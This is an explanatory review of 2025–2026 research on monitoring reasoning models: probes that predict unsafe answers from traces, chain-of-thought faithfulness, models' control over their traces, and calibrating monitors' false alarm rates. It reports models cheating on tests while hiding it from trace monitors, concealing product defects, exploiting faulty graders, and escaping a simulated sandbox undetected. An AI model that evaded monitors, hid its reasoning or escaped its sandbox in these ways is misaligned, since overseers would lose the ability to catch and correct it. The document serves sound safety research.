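They treated "safe" as the class to detect, so precision is the share of "safe" predictions that were right, and recall is the share of safe answers that the tool labelled "safe". The table gives F1 scores as percentages for s1.1-7B with traces of up to 500 tokens.

| Tool | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
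|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmfulness classifier, whole trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe was clearly best on all three sets. ModernBERT was the best of the text-based tools on HarmBench but barely beat guessing on SORRY-Bench.

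An F1 score does not directly give the false alarm rate or the share of unsafe answers caught. Suppose the probe's precision and recall for safe answers on StrongReject were both 69.1%. Out of 1,000 answers, 270 would be safe, and the probe would correctly classify 187 of them and wrongly flag the other 83, a false alarm rate of 31%. It would catch 89% of the unsafe answers. If GPT-4.1-nano's precision and recall were also equal, it would catch 82% with a false alarm rate of 48%. At these false alarm rates, neither could run unattended in a service where most answers are safe.

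The study also doesn't show how often the probe would flag replies to ordinary requests, such as a request for a recipe or a tax question, because all the safe answers in the data were to harmful prompts.

The probe's lead depends partly on the measure. Chan and colleagues also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing gives a score equal to the percentage of safe answers. The table compares the probe with the best text-based score for each model on StrongReject.

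| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text tool | Area, probe | Area, best text tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe had the highest F1 score for every model, but it led clearly on area under the curve for only two of the five. It was about level for two others and 6.9 points behind for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where a harmfulness classifier that scored the trace paragraph by paragraph did better. That classifier's threshold was meant for judging answers, not for predicting from traces whether answers would be unsafe. With a better threshold, it might have matched the probe's F1 score on some models. GPT-4.1-nano has no area score because it output only a verdict.

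### People and larger judges on the same task

Chan and colleagues also gave 60 of the examples to seven graduate students in computer science. Some first saw 100 labelled examples, and the others saw none. Those who had seen labelled examples did slightly worse, with an average F1 of 0.52 compared with 0.57, and accuracy of 76% compared with 78%. If the 60 examples had the same mix as the full set, always answering "unsafe" would have been right about 73% of the time.

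The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, had the highest F1 score in this test. GPT-4.1, a larger model than the one in the main comparison, also scored lower than the probe, even with all 100 examples in its prompt. The test had only 60 cases, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but it agrees with the larger tests.

In interviews afterwards, the students said the traces rarely gave a definite sign of what the answer would be. Those who had seen the labelled examples seemed to have picked up irrelevant patterns, such as the length of the trace. One student estimated that studying the 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours.

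The probe worked with as few as 50 training examples. A more flexible classifier, a small neural network trained on the same activations, never predicted the rarer class when data was scarce, so its F1 score was 0.

### Predicting before the reasoning ends

An early warning is more useful because the system can then stop the reasoning as well as the answer. Chan and colleagues tested early prediction on s1.1-7B, using traces of up to 4,000 tokens, averaging about 240 sentences. Given the first 30 to 40 sentences, a probe predicted the answer the model would give 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. With five sentences or fewer, F1 fell to between 35 and 40.

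Probes trained on complete traces predicted the outcome ahead of time better than probes trained specifically to do so. This suggests that the outcome is often settled early in the reasoning.

In a second test, Chan and colleagues gave the probe a fixed share of each trace. F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. They conclude that a monitor needs about half the trace for a reliable prediction. On the two DeepSeek models, however, the scores levelled off.

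The probe's starting value of 50 is nearly as high as the 52.1 that GPT-4.1-nano scored with a complete short trace, so much of the probe's performance seems to come from the prompt. Some requests are more likely to be refused than others, and a classifier can learn which. A word-frequency classifier on the prompt would have shown how much of this performance requires activations, but the study did not include one.

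### Using the whole trace instead of one token

Chan's probe used the activations at a single token. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) found that single-token readings are unstable. The predicted probability of harm changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

To fix this, they pool the activations over the prompt and the trace. If an activation is 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 at three successive tokens, a last-token probe uses 0.2, average pooling gives 0.4 and max pooling gives 0.9. Pooling therefore lets a strong signal early in the trace affect the prediction. Their probes are small neural networks that combine several layers, which makes them slightly more complex than linear probes.

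The study tested seven reasoning models on WildGuardTest, a public set of prompts, and used a guard model to label the answers. For comparison, three other language models read each trace and predicted whether the answer would be harmful. The table gives AUROC. The probes were trained on the monitored model's own traces.

| Monitored model | Best of three judge models | Probe, last token | Probe, max pooling |
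|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.852 | 0.833 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.968 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.833 | 0.871 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.848 | 0.934 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.750 | 0.837 | 0.963 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.791 | 0.712 | 0.934 |

Max pooling beat the judges by at least 8 points on all seven models, while the last-token probe beat them on only five. The original study may therefore have underestimated how much predictive information the activations contain. The judges were at a disadvantage, though, because they were only prompted, while the probes were trained on the task.

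The trace and the answer differed in harmfulness in 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues looked only at harmful answers that followed a safe-looking trace, the probes caught about 40% of them at a 5% false alarm rate. That is much worse than the AUROC figures suggest, but a monitor that looks for harmful text in the trace would by definition miss nearly all of these cases.

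Performance also fell on unfamiliar data. When probes trained on one safety dataset were tested on another, Aegis, their AUROC was 0.875 for Qwen3-4B, 0.726 for Qwen3-14B and 0.307, worse than guessing, for Gemma-4-12B. Chrabąszcz and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding a second classifier that uses how the probe's output changes over the trace, such as its trend and where it settles. Trained on examples from Aegis, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.846 to 0.933 on the seven models. An operator would need labelled examples from their own traffic to do the same.

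A probe needs more of the trace for some kinds of failure than for others. Predictions of harmful answers kept improving as the trace went on. For errors in mathematics, the first 5% of the trace was nearly as informative as all of it, although those errors were harder to predict overall.

### False alarms once the answer is visible

Text classifiers do about as well as probes once they can read the answer itself. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes and text monitors on complete answers by Qwen2.5-32B to jailbreak prompts. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, and Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 4 billion parameters, had 0.996. But the guard model needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as another probe, whose AUROC was 0.971.

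In the same study, Guan and colleagues chose thresholds on a calibration set with only 51 safe answers, and false alarm rates on the test set exceeded their targets. With a target of 5%, the rate was 19.0% for the best probe and 5.6% for the guard model. With a target of 1%, the rates were 3.9% and 2.1%, respectively.

Much lower false alarm rates are possible on ordinary text. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes that classify an answer while the model is writing it, for a range of recent open models. The best probe falsely flagged 0.01% of harmless answers. If it also caught 80% of harmful answers at that threshold, about 89% of its alarms would be correct in a service where one output in a thousand is harmful. No comparable false alarm rate is available for the harder task of predicting the answer from the trace.

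### Nine tests of trace analysis

If small classifiers beat language models at predicting refusals, they may also beat them at predicting other behaviour from a trace. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks to test this. They compared three kinds of probe and a word-frequency classifier with GPT-5.2, which read the same traces under four prompts. The small tools did better on six of the nine tasks.

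The main score multiplied the share of positive cases a tool recognised by the share of negative cases it recognised. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always giving the same answer scores 0. Each tool also had to work on unfamiliar data, which in some tasks meant training on one subject and testing on another.

The small tools' largest advantage was in predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. All the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on unfamiliar data, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance. It nearly always predicted that Qwen3-32B was about to stop. In one version, it predicted this for every example, though Qwen3-32B stopped within 100 tokens in only half of them.

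In another task, a user repeatedly told Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong. The model had a command that it was told would delete it, and the tools had to predict whether it would use the command in its next reply. Two of the probes had the best main scores, but GPT-5.2 ranked the cases about as well when it gave a confidence score, as measured by AUROC. The difference in main scores came from poorly chosen thresholds.

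Two tasks asked whether a hint had influenced the model's answer, and here the results were mixed:

- **A user's opinion.** The model judged moral dilemmas after the user had stated a view. On familiar data, GPT-5.2 scored 0.825 and a linear probe 0.809. When the subject changed to detecting sarcasm, both fell to about chance, and word counts lost the least.
- **A professor's opinion.** The prompt attributed an answer to a Stanford professor. GPT-5.2 led on familiar data with 0.77 but fell to 0.46 on new questions. Word counts fell from 0.65 to 0.40. One type of probe did best on the new questions, with 0.67.

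For the first of these tasks, Ivanova and colleagues also tried a signal based only on token probabilities. They interrupted the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer, and measured the entropy of that answer. Higher entropy indicated that the user's opinion had swayed the model, with an AUROC of 0.83, which was competitive with the best tools. They consider this a flaw in the task, because a tool could score well by detecting uncertainty instead of deference.

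Every tool failed to predict the confidence the model would state in a later turn. On unfamiliar data, the probes and word counts scored close to zero, well below the coin-flip baseline.

These results support trying a small classifier before a judge model, but they do not show that one will work for safety, because none of the tasks described here is about harmful answers. Ivanova and colleagues tried only one judge model, at a medium reasoning setting, and they don't rule out that a better prompt or model would do well.

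### Markers in the agent's reasoning

A monitor for an agent has to predict unsafe actions from a series of steps. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model with 4 or 8 billion parameters to read the agent's steps, and a small network estimates the risk from that model's activations. The 8-billion-parameter version correctly classified 85.5% of one set of agent runs, compared with 51.5% for GPT-5.2. The method can run locally and works even if the agent's own activations are unavailable, but it again requires a second model.

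In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) instead train the agent to make its reasoning easier to monitor. The agent learns to write special tokens in its trace. One comes before a new working answer, which is the answer the agent would give if it had to stop there. Two others show whether it will continue reasoning or stop. A simple program can then extract each working answer without interpreting the rest of the trace.

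To create the training data, Cui and colleagues cut existing traces after each step and had the model answer at that point. They inserted an answer into the trace, with a marker, only when it differed from the previous one. Fine-tuning on these traces did not reduce performance on the main tasks. Prompting alone did not work because models tended to repeat the first answer they had written.

In the safety test, the agent had to collect objects in a grid world while obeying a rule such as "avoid water", and it failed if it broke the rule too many times. A program checked every proposed move against rules derived from earlier games and stored the most recent safe move. If the agent's reasoning ended in an unsafe move, the program replaced it with the stored move, or with no move if none was stored.

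In over 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe move, the agent had considered a safe move that the program could recover. The success rate rose from 46% to 96%, and the checking used no language model.

Some of this improvement would probably have happened without the markers. A program that blocked every unsafe move would also prevent most violations, and Cui and colleagues did not report the success rate of such a program. The test covered only 30 scenarios, each run once. Average reward before penalties fell from 4.64 to 3.99, so the agent gave up some reward to stay within the rules.

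Classification was still difficult for a language model. Cui and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to label the agent's reasoning as leading to a safe or unsafe move. Its F1 score varied between 12% and 66% during training with markers, and never exceeded 49% without them. The program's F1 score was 99.54%, because the forbidden tiles are easy to specify. The markers make a proposed action easy to find, but the operator still needs a way to tell whether it is safe. A program could check a bank transfer by comparing the recipient with the one the user named, but there is no such simple rule for a written answer about chemicals.

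## When the reasoning trace leaves out what matters

A monitor that reads a reasoning trace can use only what the model wrote there. If an agent copies the expected test results into its code and never mentions doing so, neither a word list nor a large judge model will detect the cheating from the trace. Such omissions may become more common as models improve.

### An incomplete trace can be enough

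Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Monitorability is less demanding. UK AISI defines it as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Suppose an agent writes, "The tests expect 7 and 12, so I'll return those." If the trace omits why the agent gave up on a general solution, it isn't fully faithful, but that sentence is still enough for a monitor to detect the cheating.

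A trace can also be easy to read but of little use. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming tasks in which code written only for the visible tests earned full reward. A judge model gave the traces 4.0 out of 4 for legibility but only 0.8 for coverage, which measures how much of the reasoning behind the answer a trace contains.

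The same work derives a limit on what a trace can add. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and Y the property the monitor looks for, such as cheating. For ideal monitors,

accuracy with the trace − accuracy with the prompt alone ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y once the prompt is known. If the trace supplies 0.02 nats, reading it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. A trace may also say a lot about the output and nothing about Y, for example if it discusses variable names but never the tests.

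### The argument that hard tasks leave a trace

The main argument for reading traces is that models need them as working memory for long chains of reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues argue. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers and so can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before they have to output text.

Models can do only so much without written reasoning, but developers keep raising that limit. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity, which are better at predicting text, can do more without written reasoning once fine-tuned. Some models also use a looped design, which runs the same layers several times for each token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly does this, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of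 Looped Language Models* (2026) studies Ouro, an open model family in which the number of loops can be varied. Because Ouro is open, local operators may also have to monitor models that leave important reasoning out of the trace.

The argument then assumes that if a model needs its trace to reach an answer, the trace will show what influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. A model diagnosing a patient may need its trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units. The patient's age can then affect the diagnosis in a single pass through the network, without appearing in the text that the monitor reads.

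The difficulty of the misbehaviour also matters. Stealing a model's weights unnoticed probably takes a lot of planning, but returning the values a test expects takes almost none. Difficulty doesn't guarantee an informative trace, however. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks.

Finally, the model has to write its reasoning in a form that a monitor can understand, and training can make this less likely. In *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, OpenAI rewarded agents for passing a check of their traces. A little of this training made the agents behave better, but with too much, they wrote traces that hid their intent and still cheated at a significant rate.

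Even if developers avoid training on the trace, training on outputs alone may still teach a model to write safe-looking traces. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing its traces the same way. And because a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, rewarding the answer also reinforces the trace.

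In two of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, traces became misleading although training involved no monitor. In one, the model was trained on hard maths problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number. It learned to write what looked like genuine work, including correct intermediate steps, and then give a negative answer.

### The hint experiments

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model changed its answer to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace did in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

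These results showed that traces were often unfaithful, but they were weak evidence about hard tasks, because a model can pick a hinted option without any reasoning and then write a justification for it. Defenders of trace monitoring replied that a trace would reveal much more if the model needed it to reach its answer.

Bürger and colleagues tested this reply on Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, including Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run locally. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without reasoning first, which rules out a justification for an answer it already had. They then compared how often the model gave that answer with and without some attribute in the prompt, such as the patient's sex:

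minimum share influenced = (rate with attribute − rate without) ÷ rate with attribute.

If a model reached the right diagnosis in 50% of runs with the attribute and 40% without it, the attribute must have influenced at least 20% of the right answers in the runs that included it. If the reasoning traces are monitorable, that influence should appear in at least 20% of the traces for those answers. If it appeared in only 2% of them, the monitorability score would be 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1, where 1 is the best possible.

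On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers that required reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the traces. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the reply, assuming that an attribute with a measurable effect is important enough to mention. Bürger and colleagues still expect traces to become monitorable when the misbehaviour itself takes many consecutive steps of reasoning, but they did not test that case.

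These findings are a bigger problem for some monitoring tasks than for others. A hospital can't rely on the trace to find out whether a patient's sex swayed a diagnosis. But traces can help monitors find out what an agent did. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study of frontier models, found that monitors with access to traces did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor.

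### Control over the reasoning text

A model that can control what goes into its trace could leave out whatever a monitor looks for. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 models had little of this control. Each of the test's more than 13,000 tasks combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain keyword. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 2.7% of its traces, compared with 61.9% of its final outputs.

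Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and longer reasoning reduced this control. Telling models they were being monitored increased it only slightly. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but warned that following instructions is only a stand-in for what a model might do to evade a monitor for its own ends.

The reassurance didn't cover every frontier model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has more control than any current model, came out before the test existed.

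An overall score can also mislead, because different kinds of control have different effects. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the ability to suppress content was sometimes associated with lower monitorability, while the ability to add content or change style was mostly associated with higher monitorability. A model that can discuss genetics without the word "chromosome" might also be able to discuss fraud without the word "fraud", which is more worrying than being able to write in lowercase on request.

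Harmless training can give a model broader control over its reasoning trace. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes a version of the open model gpt-oss-20b that learned to adopt personas in its reasoning. It also became better at following instructions it had not practised, including instructions to suppress words, although it still complied less in longer traces.

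### The measurements of late 2026

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, is less optimistic than the company's March report. As proxies for monitorability, it studies how well a model solves problems without writing a reasoning trace and how well it controls the traces it writes. Some architecture changes and lower perplexity after pretraining improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the trace.

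The finding on reinforcement learning differs from OpenAI's March result, in which control in a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3 fell more than tenfold during such training. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards. OpenAI calls both stand-ins imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, so the stand-ins measure what a model could omit, not how often it does.

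On 2 December, UK AISI published the measurements behind its warning about weakening monitorability. Taylor and colleagues write that some of the decline was faster than they expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, gives figures for three of the tests.

The first measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, a model can now do a much wider range of tasks without leaving any trace of its reasoning.

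In the second test, AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test covered only explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often models omit content without being told to.

The third test asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach and do. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. A newer model, which AISI calls only DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that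 needed the most complex actions.

This monitor saw only actions, so the 45% doesn't measure how informative the traces were. It does show why traces matter, because a monitor will depend more on them if agents get better at making harmful actions look ordinary. The other two tests suggest that models can also leave more of their reasoning out of the traces.

### Training traces to be informative

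Developers may be able to reverse some of this with further training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its trace makes its output easier to predict. The reward needs no labels or monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

For each prompt, the model writes n traces, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for the i-th pair is

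rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where x is the prompt and |oᵢ| the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are four traces and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35) = 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four traces, the reward is 0, because the trace made no difference.

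A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that links traces to outputs. A penalty discourages this by keeping the outputs that follow a given trace close to what they were before. The method also caps the reward for traces that are already informative, so that training focuses on the others.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose traces earlier training had made worse:

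- **Shortened traces.** They trained GPT-OSS-120B to use fewer reasoning tokens, and a judge's average rating of its traces on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in tokens. On competition maths, it recovered only 24%.
- **Evading a monitor.** A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding it from a monitor of its traces. The training cut its cheating from 86.3% of solutions to 26.6%. The monitor's recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and its false alarm rate from 2.9% to 3.9%.
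- **Hiding product defects.** GPT-OSS-120B had learned, from invented documents, to conceal faults from customers and to avoid revealing this in its reasoning. Outright denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases with a defect, and recall on the denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

In the programming test, undetected cheating fell from about 851 in 1,000 solutions to about 167, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating. When training instead rewarded length and produced traces about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating, so length can't explain the gain. But for the shortened traces, rewarding length was competitive with the new method.

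The training also helped R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model from Chan and colleagues' study of predicting unsafe answers, whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. Anwar and colleagues repeated that kind of test with a linear probe on the activations and two language models that read partial traces. The table gives each monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe answers and the share of unsafe answers it recognised. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

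| Prompt set | GPT-4.1-nano, before → after | Qwen3.5-35B, before → after | Linear probe, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5 → 70.2 | 63.8 → 74.6 | 71.4 → 80.2 |
| StrongReject | 64.1 → 67.4 | 68.1 → 73.4 | 74.1 → 77.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3 → 66.1 | 64.5 → 69.8 | 68.5 → 73.6 |

All nine scores improved, partly because the model less often gave a safe answer after planning to comply with a harmful request. The probe still outperformed both readers. The traces became better predictors, but they did not influence the answers more in these tests, so it is unclear whether they became more faithful.

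It is unclear whether the gains will last. In their earlier work, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B exactly how a similar reward was computed and how to exploit it. The share of traces that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 26.0%, though a judge found open attempts to game the reward in only 1.1% of cases. A more capable model might exploit the reward better. The researchers also have not established how well the gains persist after further training or under deliberate attempts at evasion.

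### What a small local reader would find

Most of these measurements used a capable language model to read the traces, so they are weak evidence of what a word list or small classifier would catch. A capable model may understand a plan stated in unusual words that a word list would miss. When the trace omits the plan, the model and the word list will usually both fail, and so will a classifier unless it picks up an indirect cue such as length.

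The safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng, describes a small experimental run in which Google put training pressure on the reasoning trace. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the trace. The share of cheating that the trace never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An operator who counted such words would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

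The linear probe's results are more encouraging for a local operator, since probes take little compute to run. But its balanced accuracy of 74% to 80% after the new training is too low for an unattended alarm. The better of the two language models, Qwen3.5-35B, has downloadable weights but is too large for a phone.

The monitored model can also read its own trace in a second pass, which takes no extra memory for weights. Anwar and colleagues show that this removes one source of error, since the monitor and the monitored model map traces to outputs in exactly the same way. It would help most if the model reasoned in a code that an outside monitor couldn't interpret. The other source of error is failing to detect bad behaviour even when the output is known, which the researchers expect to dominate in current models. Reading its own trace therefore won't help a small model that can't detect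 a dangerous answer.

Small open models may also differ from the frontier models that OpenAI and UK AISI tested. They can presumably do less without writing out their reasoning, and in OpenAI's March study smaller open models had less control over their traces. Both differences should make their traces more informative. But developers often train small models on text from larger ones, and OpenAI lists model-generated data among the things that can increase control. Short traces are also useful on slow hardware, and training a model to produce them can remove information a monitor needs. The failures in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B show that small size does not guarantee an informative trace.

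Downloaded weights stay the same until someone replaces them, so a local operator's test results stay valid for longer than they would with a hosted model. To repeat the hint test, the operator only has to run the same questions with and without a hint and count how often the answer changes. Checking the traces is harder to automate. A search for "woman", for example, would find every trace that repeats the patient's details, including those that never say whether her sex affected the diagnosis.

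## The model's own signals measured against an external judge

A model's own signals can be compared fairly with a judge only if both produce alarms in the same way and at the same false alarm rate. Otherwise one can appear to catch more just because it flags more.

### Setting the threshold

Schirmer and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm at the first step that scores below the threshold λ, so it flags an answer whenever the answer's lowest step score is below λ. Calibration therefore requires only the lowest score from each answer. Long answers have more steps that could score low, so a single threshold may flag long safe answers more often than short safe ones.

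Under their conformal risk control rule, n/(n+1) · R(λ) + 1/(n+1) must not exceed the target ε. If the monitor flags k of the n safe calibration examples, R(λ) is k/n and the rule becomes

k ≤ ε(n + 1) − 1.

With 99 safe examples and a 5% target, k can be at most 4. The operator takes the lowest step score from each example, sorts these 99 scores, and sets λ equal to the fifth lowest, which leaves four below it. With a 1% target, k must be 0, so λ is the lowest score, and a single unusual example can determine it.

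The guarantee holds only on average, so the false alarm rate for a particular calibration set may miss the target, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out. With 99 calibration examples and a 5% target, a binomial calculation gives a 44% chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 5% and about a 10% chance that it exceeds 8%.

Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, which keeps the rate within the limit for a chosen share of calibration sets. If that share is 90%, the monitor may flag only one of the 99 examples instead of four. A 1% limit would then require at least 230 safe examples, even if the monitor flagged none of them. The stricter rule also lowers the threshold, so the monitor catches fewer unsafe outputs.

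An operator can instead limit missed detections by applying the same rule to unsafe examples and choosing the lowest λ that satisfies it. With 99 unsafe examples and a 10% limit, the monitor may miss at most nine. But if one output in a thousand is harmful, collecting 99 unsafe examples from live traffic means checking about 99,000 outputs.

Calibration cannot add information that the signal lacks, as with the near-zero token entropies that Mudgal measured in small models.

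### When live traffic stops resembling the calibration set

The guarantee holds only if the calibration examples and the live outputs come from the same distribution. A false alarm limit concerns only safe outputs, so a change in what those look like can break it, though a rise in the number of unsafe outputs doesn't by itself. Such a change could occur if a hospital calibrates on discharge letters and then lets staff ask about laboratory results. A new system prompt, a different sampling temperature or a compressed version of the model can also change the token probabilities, even if the questions stay the same.

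*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* gives a bound for a fixed threshold:

new rate ≤ old rate + d,

where d is the largest increase in the rate at any threshold. If the old rate is 5% and d is 7 percentage points, the new rate can reach 12%. The operator needs labelled examples of the new traffic to estimate d, and with those it would be better to recalibrate.

Fixed thresholds often miss their targets after the data shifts. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applied the rule to errors in the outputs a system releases, rather than to false alarms. When the test data came from later articles or different source documents, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 configurations, while a threshold that kept adjusting during use missed it in one. When the researchers calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, both versions missed the target in 14 of 16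 runs. The target was almost impossible to meet in those cases, because the average error was between 0.40 and 0.84 and the limit was 0.10.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports a similar failure on school maths problems with a 5% limit on the error rate. Under two kinds of shift, conformal risk control exceeded the limit in all ten runs, with error rates of 5.4% and 14.6%.

The results for agents are more encouraging. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) studied agents' tool calls through nine stages of gradual drift. Recalibrating during use kept the worst violation rate between 0.1% and 0.5%, and one set of fixed thresholds also stayed within its limit, at 0.5% to 1.0%. But the formal guarantee did not cover tools missing from the calibration data, so an agent loses the guarantee when it gets a new tool. Recalibration also requires a person or another model to keep labelling recent outputs.

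### Token probabilities against a maths verifier

Schirmer and colleagues tested token probabilities and an external model on the same task with the same thresholding methods. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote step-by-step solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset and got 26% of them right. OpenAI's o3-mini compared each final answer with the reference solution and labelled it right or wrong.

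One version of the monitor used Mistral's own probabilities. The score of step k was

s_k = min log p(w_j),

where the minimum is over the tokens w_j in that step. A single unlikely token was therefore enough to make a step look suspicious. Of the ways Schirmer and colleagues tried to combine the probabilities, this was the most informative. Self-certainty did about as well.

The other version used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained to estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. It has about as many parameters as Mistral, so running it locally roughly doubles the memory needed for weights.

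With the false alarm target near 30%, the verifier caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the log-probabilities caught about half. Flagging 30% of solutions at random would have caught 30% of the wrong ones. The verifier's lead over the log-probabilities was substantial with all four methods of turning scores into alarms.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 of Mistral's solutions, of which 260 would be right and 740 wrong.

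| | No monitor | Token log-probabilities | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions caught | 0 | 370 | 666 |
| Right solutions flagged | 0 | 78 | 78 |
| Solutions let through | 1,000 | 552 | 256 |
| Share of those that are right | 26% | 33% | 71% |

When the monitor uses log-probabilities, two thirds of the solutions it passes are wrong. A user who trusted all of them would be only slightly better off than one with no monitor.

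Schirmer and colleagues also measured detection delay, the share of a solution's steps already written when the monitor correctly raises an alarm. With the verifier's scores, the simple thresholds flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps, so stopping there would save roughly half the tokens in each flagged solution. Detection delay doesn't measure how quickly the monitor reacts to a mistake, because it is counted from the first step rather than the first error. It also excludes wrong solutions that the monitor never flags.

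The simple thresholds were compared with e-valuators, a more elaborate method that accumulates evidence across steps. An e-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be for a wrong solution than for a right one. For a 5% false alarm limit, the basic version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 20. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions than the thresholds but flagged them much later. On Mistral, the basic version exceeded its false alarm limit when that limit was set at 5% and at 10%. The choice of signal mattered more than the method of turning it into an alarm.

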